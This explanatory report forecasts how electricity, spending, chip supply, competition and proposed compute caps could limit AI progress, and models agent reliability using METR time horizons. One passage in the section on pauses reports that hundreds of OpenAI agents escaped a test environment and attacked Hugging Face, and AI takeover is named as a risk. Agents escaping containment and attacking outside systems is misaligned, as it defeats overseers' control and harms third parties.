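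Electricity could become the main limit on the growth of computing power within a few years. Epoch AI reports that AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York state. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grows 1.4-fold, electricity demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from an assumed 30 gigawatts, it would reach roughly 160 to 170 gigawatts after three years, about a third of average US electricity use.

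### Tests of scarcity

Rental prices can show whether chips are scarce. An ageing chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. If its price holds steady or rises, customers are probably short of computing power. But a high rental price doesn't show the cause, because a shortage of either memory or electricity would raise it.

If the price of a given type of high-bandwidth memory rises while the prices of packaging and logic dies stay flat, memory is the likely bottleneck. Total spending on memory is a less reliable sign because it also rises when designers put more memory on each chip.

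If companies own chips that they can't switch on, however, the shortage is of power or buildings, and producing more chips wouldn't help. Some idle chips are normal when the stock grows this fast, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. An extra three months of delay would therefore leave another fifth of those chips idle. A growing delay would be evidence of a power bottleneck, but a large, stable number of idle chips would not.

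In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### The money limit

After reporting first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. The table extends that growth rate to later years and compares the spending with US gross domestic product (GDP), which is about $32 trillion in 2026. It assumes GDP grows 5% a year, including inflation.

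| Year | Capital spending by the four firms at 77% growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 10.9% |

The United States is a reasonable yardstick, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI. US private investment, including housing and machinery, is usually a little under a fifth of GDP. The four companies would therefore need to spend, as a share of GDP, more than half of what all private investors spend today. The table overstates the direct burden, because the companies also invest abroad and in things other than AI. AI data centres, hardware and networking alone accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier, Epoch AI reports.

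A slower trend delays the limit by about a year. Capital spending by the four largest cloud companies roughly quadrupled between GPT-4's release in 2023 and mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Another quadrupling would bring their spending to $2.9 trillion in 2029, about 8% of GDP.

Companies have so far paid for most of this from their own earnings. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Investors may be willing to pay for growth through 2027, but they cannot finance 77% growth indefinitely.

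Spending growth of 77% and compute growth of 2.5-fold are consistent if each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different companies and periods. If spending growth fell to 20% a year, the capacity added each year would grow about 1.7-fold. Even with constant spending, it would grow 1.4-fold, doubling every two years instead of every nine months.

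### How a slowdown would delay longer time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much more slowly METR's time horizon would grow if the growth of compute slowed. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Once research has settled into a steady pace, this gives:

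growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

Here r is the return to research, and γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the equation becomes:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that γ must also have been roughly constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

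To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. Their estimate of the slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

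They then estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch's data. They combined these estimates with OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, reported by *The Information*. They assumed that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

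A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose each doubling takes 7 months before the slowdown and 14 months after it. A milestone that is two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 14 months late, and one that is eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left to reach the same milestone when compute slows.

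Accounting for human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year, barely changes the result. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing γ to fall as models grow matters much more, raising the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success from two years to seven.

Developments since the forecast are evidence against the idea that time horizons grow in strict proportion to compute. At OpenAI, the two had grown at nearly the same rate, roughly 3.3-fold a year. If horizons now double every four months, as Anthropic reports, they grow eightfold a year, and under the formula, compute must grow about as fast. But Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in spending, multiplied by the 1.4-fold improvement in computing per dollar, gives compute growth of only about 5.6-fold. Better training methods, help from AI in research or errors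 in the horizon estimates could explain the difference.

Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because their main model leaves out research labour. Their dates are therefore pessimistic if research labour can replace experiment compute. They show how far AI could fall behind its past trend if chips limit research.

### Loops that add compute

So far, the supply of compute has depended on outside investors and manufacturers. AI can also increase the supply itself, in two ways.

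The first is through revenue. More capable models attract more paying customers, and developers spend the revenue on chips, which they use to train still more capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that money came from investors expecting future revenue, so spending on compute can exceed what sales would fund for a while. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that it could relieve shortages of data as well as compute.

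The revenue loop can also ease the limit on spending. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, spending $4 trillion a year on chips would be easier to afford. But the economy would have to grow before the money ran out, and that requires AI to be useful well beyond AI research.

The second way is through hardware. AI systems could help engineers design chips that do more with the same silicon and power, and help factories produce more chips. Hardware and software would then improve each other, since cheaper computing allows more experiments and more automated researchers, and better AI helps design the next chips.

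### The network model

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined technological and economic feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

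An example with invented numbers shows how two weak loops can add up to a strong one. It covers only software and chips, and treats progress as a series of rounds. Each entry in the table below is the percentage by which the row's technology improves in one round if the column's technology improved by 1% in the previous round.

| | After a 1% improvement in software | After a 1% improvement in chips |
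|---|---|---|
| Software improves by | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Chips improve by | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 0.8 is the equivalent of the three-factor product for algorithms. Because it is below 1, software progress would fade on its own. The 0.3 in the bottom right corner means that chip progress on its own would fade even faster. The other two entries describe how progress in each technology affects the other.

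Suppose software improves by 1% at the start and chips do not improve at all. The improvements in later rounds are:

| Round | Software, without chips | Software, with chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.79% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.80% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.86% | 0.36% |

Software improves by less each round without chips, but with chips, the improvements shrink at first and then grow by about 1.1% per round. This long-run growth factor, about 1.01, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of entries. Progress accelerates if it exceeds 1.

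Two technologies that cannot sustain acceleration alone can do so together if their effects on each other are strong enough. Subtracting each technology's effect on itself from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Multiplying their effects on each other gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Progress accelerates because the second product is larger. If the effect of chips on software were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the second product would be 0.135 and progress would fade. Small errors in estimating the effects between technologies can therefore reverse the conclusion, and these effects are harder to measure than either technology alone.

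Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. They found that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The simulation supports the claim that modest automation outside software could make a large difference. It is weaker evidence for the six-year date, because neither the model nor the Jones equation has been tested at such growth rates.

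### Why these loops are slower than software

An eigenvalue above 1 means each round brings more progress than the last, but it doesn't determine how long a round takes. Researchers can test a better algorithm and start using it within weeks, or within months if they have to retrain the model. Better chips take far longer because engineers must design and test them and manufacturers must produce them. If the factories are full, companies must also build new ones, which usually takes years.

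A software improvement works on every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design affects only new chips. Suppose the world's stock of computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year. If a better design doubles the capacity of every chip sold during that year, the stock grows fourfold instead, ending the year 1.6 times as large as it would have been. An algorithm that does the same work with half the operations doubles the useful capacity of the whole stock as soon as developers adopt it.

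The revenue loop is also slow, because customers need time to adopt a new model and a developer that spends the proceeds on a new site has to wait up to two years for it to open. Advance orders and borrowed money shorten the wait only if the builders predicted demand correctly. A software intelligence explosion lasting less than a year would therefore run mostly on chips that companies had already installed or ordered. The revenue and hardware loops would matter more in an acceleration lasting several years, when new chips could raise the limit on software research.

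## How competition between developers changes the pace

Several rival developers share the world's AI chips, so the total supply alone does not determine how fast the best system improves. Competition pushes developers to spend more, but it also splits the chips among companies that run many of the same experiments in secret.

### More money, and the chips it can buy

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, an early attempt to forecast AI progress from computing power, spending on training, chips and research grows faster once AI systems become impressive enough, until it reaches a ceiling. Rivalry helps explain why spending would respond this way. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

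In the short run, the extra money developers spend on chips may raise prices more than it raises output. Until manufacturers build more packaging and memory capacity, a developer that outbids a rival mostly takes chips the rival would have used. Competition also holds down what developers can charge, which leaves them less revenue to spend on chips.

Forecasts that extrapolate from past spending include the effect of past competition but don't separate it from other causes. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, based their forecast of time horizons on OpenAI's spending plans, which presumably reflect what OpenAI expects its rivals to do.

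### Five companies running the same experiments

Duplication between rivals is one reason for λ, the crowding exponent in the Jones equation, to fall below 1.

Suppose five companies each run 10 experiments. Eight of the 10 test obvious ideas that all five companies try, and the other two are original. Together the companies learn 18 different things: the 8 shared results and 2 from each company. They have run five times as many experiments as one company would alone, but learned only 1.8 times as much. Since 5^0.37 is about 1.8, the exponent λ is about 0.37. If no experiments overlapped, the companies would learn 50 things and λ would be 1.

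The five companies know 18 results between them. If they keep their results secret, each knows only 10, and the leader moves no faster than it would without rivals. A single company with all the chips could skip the 32 repeated experiments and test something else.

When research effort grows steadily, this waste delays progress without slowing it permanently. The Jones equation implies that a company with a fifth of the effort ends up with algorithmic efficiency lower by a factor of 5^r, where r is the return to research. At r = 1 and a threefold yearly gain, it trails by about 18 months but improves at the same rate. The loss is more serious once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, because each company's automated researchers run only on its own share. With a fifth of the chips, every doubling of efficiency takes 5^λ times as long, or 2.2 times at λ = 0.5.

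A value of λ estimated from a whole field reflects duplicated work between rivals, so it may be too low for one company's automated workforce. A company could assign each of its AI researchers a different idea. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would lead the company to duplicate its own work.

Most forecasts model either one leading company or the whole economy, which avoids these questions. Cunningham and colleagues say that readers can interpret output in their model as a country's GDP or as one AI company's revenue, but neither interpretation includes a second company that repeats the first one's work.

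### How quickly results reach rivals

Companies learn from rivals' products, publications and former employees despite efforts at secrecy, which avoids some duplicated work. This also keeps the race close, because a lead that others can copy within months is worth less, and a company must keep innovating to maintain it.

Chinese companies are the best-studied case of developers trailing the US frontier. They also produce most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their lag roughly indicates how far open models trail the best closed ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so the article adds about two months because US companies often use their best models internally before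 releasing them.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that leading Chinese developers would lag leading US ones by about 13 months without copying, based on past trends and the US developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in AI compute. It estimates that distillation from US models shortens this lag by roughly 6.5 months. A ChinaTalk writer suspects that followers gain more than that. Training tasks that a leading company buys at a premium often cost far less a few months later, and a follower doesn't have to pay for the experiments that showed which methods work.

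These estimates rest on scarce evidence, such as distillation experiments published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers also guard their research methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted parts of METR's report because details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

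Followers can speed up progress at the frontier, even though catching up does not itself advance it. A follower that saves compute by copying can use it for original experiments, and a follower close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry. Forecasts based on a single company's research leave out both effects.

### Customers or research

Each developer has to split its scarce chips between serving customers and doing research. Serving customers brings in money for more chips, and research helps the developer keep those customers when rivals release their next models.

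Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should use about as much compute for training as for running its models, if it can trade one for the other. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute for training and 40 for serving customers, and each doubling of training compute halves the compute needed to serve answers of the same quality. Moving to 20 and 20 cuts the total from 50 units to 40, but going further, to 40 and 10, brings it back to 50.

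Epoch AI found that OpenAI's figures roughly fitted this rule when it was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took about three times as much compute as generating one, so training took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens. However, the argument applies to the training of a released model, not to experiments.

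Experiments take most of the research compute, about 90% of it at OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite Denain and Wu, who estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies in 2026, and Morrison and colleagues found the same pattern for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

If nearly all research compute goes to experiments, rivals could be duplicating much of each other's work. Developers could also train a much larger model without buying chips by pausing some experiments. A shortage of training compute may therefore be partly a choice, and a company that feared losing its lead could temporarily reverse it.

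The division of compute is changing quickly as AI agents take over programming. If coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute really grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, it must have started at 1% or less, because a share cannot exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July. The share could grow another 100-fold only if it was still 1% or less in July. Further growth in automated research will increasingly have to come at the expense of experiments, training or customers.

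### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of how competition affects developers' choices. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is then safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

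The teams' best choices depend on what they know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ (delta) between the two most capable teams. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing if s − Δ, the value of winning that way, exceeds (1 − e) × s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which overtaking doesn't pay:

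s = Δ / e

This again has a maximum of 1. The gap between the top two of n teams averages μ/(n+1), so it shrinks as more teams join. The table uses μ = 1 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average chance of disaster if everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More rivals make a disaster more likely, and so does more information about the teams' capabilities. Information can help in a single race, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But close races are common, and a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions sharply. The danger is smaller if capability matters much more than risk-taking. With two teams, no information and μ = 2, where μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, both teams choose full safety.

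The percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts. The model does not include time, so it cannot predict how much faster a race would go. It assumes one decisive winner, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and can change course in between. It assigns capability at random, while real companies gain much of theirs by buying chips. It also leaves out agreements between teams and government regulation.

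Some company policies resemble the model's logic. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In November 2026, however, OpenAI went against the model's recommendation on sharing information by publishing how well its models predict text, a measure of pretraining progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He argued, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the industry needs a shared measure before it can agree on safety standards. The model does not include agreements, so it does not account for this benefit.

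### Capping research compute

Most forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Since the summer of 2026, several groups have treated deliberate slowing, or "pacing", as something policy could change. The most specific proposals would limit the share of its compute a company may use to make its models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published several. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the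 jobs by purpose and regularly publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

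Including customers' data that the company trains on brings the capabilities share to 66% before and 20% after. The proposed cap of 15% is somewhat stricter than the example.

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A calculation based on a company's compute gives a similar figure. Lowering the share used for research from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months and then follows its old path 13 months late. If compute limits research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, capabilities should eventually run about 13 months late too. If total compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 19 months.

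This calculation ignores the feedback from automated research, which could make the delay shorter or longer. If the cap makes progress three times as slow during an acceleration that would otherwise have lasted six months, the acceleration takes 18 months, a delay of one year. For an acceleration that would have lasted two months, the delay is four months, and for one that would have lasted two years, it is four years. The estimate therefore depends on how fast an uncapped acceleration would be, which forecasters dispute.

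Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare stricter measures. The AI Futures Project noted in August that limiting research to a constant share of compute gains time mostly while AI systems are still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

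For this reason, the group also suggested that companies be allowed to use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. According to the group's model, progress would be faster at first than under the minimum shares, and slower later. The rule would slow a fast acceleration more than a slow one, so people who doubt that an explosion is coming would have less reason to object.

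A cap on the share of compute used for research also allows more research compute as the company grows. Chips moved from research to customers earn revenue, which pays for more chips, and 15% of a larger stock may be a lot of research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a proposal from June 2026, includes a hard limit on a company's total research compute, which would not rise with its revenue.

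### Loopholes and doubts about compute caps

A cap works only if outsiders can tell what companies do with their chips. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, argues that this applies to nearly every limit on research, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. He therefore wants companies to start publishing audited figures on how they use their chips before anyone agrees on a cap (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

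In a supplement on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

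Companies could also find legal ways around the limit. For example, the AI Futures Project says a developer could pay an outside firm to generate training data, which would count as serving a customer. Some research also improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any job with a positive effect on capabilities against the cap, but they admit they can't give a precise definition.

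A compute cap may achieve less than the calculation suggests if better algorithms are replacing computing power. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this point when OpenAI published its pretraining figures, noting that much of the recent speedup seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. This objection applies less to a cap on all research compute than to a cap on training runs, because researchers also need chips to find more efficient methods.

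Rules that only require more safety research may have no effect on the pace of capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety compute comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits to customers.

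### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Signatories included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Shivam quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

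Two developers have nevertheless paused some of their work. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, including its largest run, for a few weeks. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it the same day.

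According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. It also pledged not to use a new model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay.

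These pauses are short compared with the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain, and a company whose experiments continue during a pause can use the results in its next run. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a longer-lasting limit on how far AI may surpass humans, which would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

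### Opposition to slowing

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity.

Some who accept the risk still doubt the remedy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. The Institute for Progress (IFP) report behind their article lists faster economic growth and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. They would intervene only if automated research passed a threshold set in advance, and would then encourage companies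 to move resources to safer work or to spreading existing AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a full pause a blunder because developers might have to resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising but says nobody has yet defined it in practice.

The most common objection to capping research compute is that China would take the lead. Amodei himself writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies are ahead of Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a cap would shorten that lead. If a 16-fold advantage in compute, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over 3 months. Cutting US research compute 4.4-fold would remove about two doublings, or 7 months, and leave a lead of about 6 months before counting what Chinese companies gain by copying.

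A ChinaTalk article concludes that limiting US compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies would also have weaker US models to learn from. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the United States' roughly ninefold advantage in total AI compute, which becomes more valuable as chips do more of the work of researchers. But he says the argument could fail if, for example, China pools its compute while US companies remain divided, or US export controls on chips break down.

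Even a large lead might not persuade US policymakers to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could do so, and none had a clear answer. She argues that anxiety about losing the race matters more than the measured gap.

Legal obstacles make an agreement between companies even harder. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Congress could create a new exemption or impose limits itself, but President Trump strongly opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks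 those votes would be hard to get at the current level of concern, though Democrats made large gains in the November elections and 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly.

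## How reliable AI agents are, and how much research time they save

How much a cap on research compute would slow a company depends partly on how much research its AI systems can do. Many forecasters estimate this from METR's 50% time horizon. They pick a task length, such as a month of skilled human work, and expect AI to take over research around the time the horizon reaches that length.

A model with a one-month horizon fails on half of all month-long projects, so this inference holds only if people or programs can easily catch the failures, or if more reliable models follow soon. How soon they do depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

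### A constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model based on METR's data. He suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its success rate then declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 0.5^(task length / H)

H is the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for task length gives the 80% horizon:

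80% horizon = H × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × H

If this is right, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of four months, that is a delay of about six and a half months. The 99% horizon would be 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon and would trail it by about two years.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the model well. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the model, its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, a ratio of 0.32, but METR estimated 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a ratio of 0.22, based on horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes posted by the forum user tdko. At a ratio of 0.09, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months, behind the 50% horizon.

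Each of these horizons has a wide margin of error, so two ratios are inconclusive. Later models are harder to test. METR has only a lower bound on the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, so dividing the 80% horizon by it gives only an upper bound on the ratio. Anthropic observed that the trend looks the same at 80% success, which suggests that the ratio has not been changing quickly but doesn't show how large it is.

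### A falling failure rate

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 0.5^((task length / H)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. The two formulas fit the available data about equally well, but Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

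In Hamilton's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, so his range of κ gives ratios from 0.15 to 0.28. The ratio for o3 corresponds to a κ of 0.74, which is inside his range, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to 0.48, which is below it and closer to the human value. The table shows the success rates for three values of κ.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | κ = 1 (Ord) | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.48 |
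|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 93% | 87% | 79% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 times as long | 18% | 27% | 34% |
| 10 times as long | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |

A low κ means an agent succeeds less often on short tasks and more often on long ones. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, but if its failure rate does fall that steeply, it would complete about one in eight tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with one in a thousand under Ord's formula.

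A falling failure rate could mean that the agent learns about a task as it works, as people do, or it could come from mixing easy and hard kinds of work. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, and its 50% horizon is half an hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 1 hour 50 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, even though its failure rate never falls during any single task. Such mixtures are realistic, since a follow-up study with METR's method found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work.

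Many jobs require success rates of 95% or 99%, but Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at those levels. Any estimate there comes from extending a fitted curve, and it depends heavily on which curve is chosen. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two years in Ord's model and by more than four years at κ = 0.48.

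### The cost of retries and checking

If a failed agent tries again and its attempts are independent, the average number of attempts per success is 1 divided by the success rate. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent needs about 1,000 attempts in Ord's model, 32 at κ = 0.7 and 8 at κ = 0.48. Every attempt uses inference compute, and in AI research often experiment compute as well, so unreliable agents make a shortage of chips worse.

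Someone must also check the results. Suppose a week-long task costs $6,000 in human pay (40 hours at $150) and one attempt by an agent costs $700 in compute. If checking were free, the agent would be cheaper as long as it succeeded on at least 12% of its attempts. If a person spends 8 hours checking each attempt, that adds $1,200, and the agent has to succeed at least 32% of the time. Even with free compute, it would have to succeed 20% of the time. The task is 2.5 horizons long for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, which would reach a 32% success rate only at the lowest κ in the table.

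The same reasoning applies to researchers' time. If checking an attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and half of the attempts succeed, each success takes an average of two rounds of checking, or 40% of the original time. The researcher is then 2.5 times as fast, however quickly the agent works. At a 20% success rate, the checking needed for each success takes as long as doing the task by hand.

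These figures assume that every attempt at a task is equally likely to succeed. If an agent fails because it lacks some skill, it will probably fail again, and retrying wastes compute. In the example with two kinds of task, most retries would go to the kind the agent is bad at.

Checking takes little time when a program can do it, as in much of the work on algorithms, but automatic checks miss a lot. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. An agent that passes such tests 80% of the time may therefore produce usable work only 40% of the time, though it might do better with feedback from a person.

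In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon" on an optimisation problem, which is the budget at which it makes as much progress as a human given the same budget. Failed attempts count against the agent because they use up the budget. The measure suits problems with a numerical goal, the part of research where agents already have an advantage.

### Why faster tasks do not make research equally fast

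Even an agent that never fails speeds up only the work it does. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 10 times as fast. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the total falls to 64% and the researcher works 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as fast. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher would still work only 1.67 times as fast.

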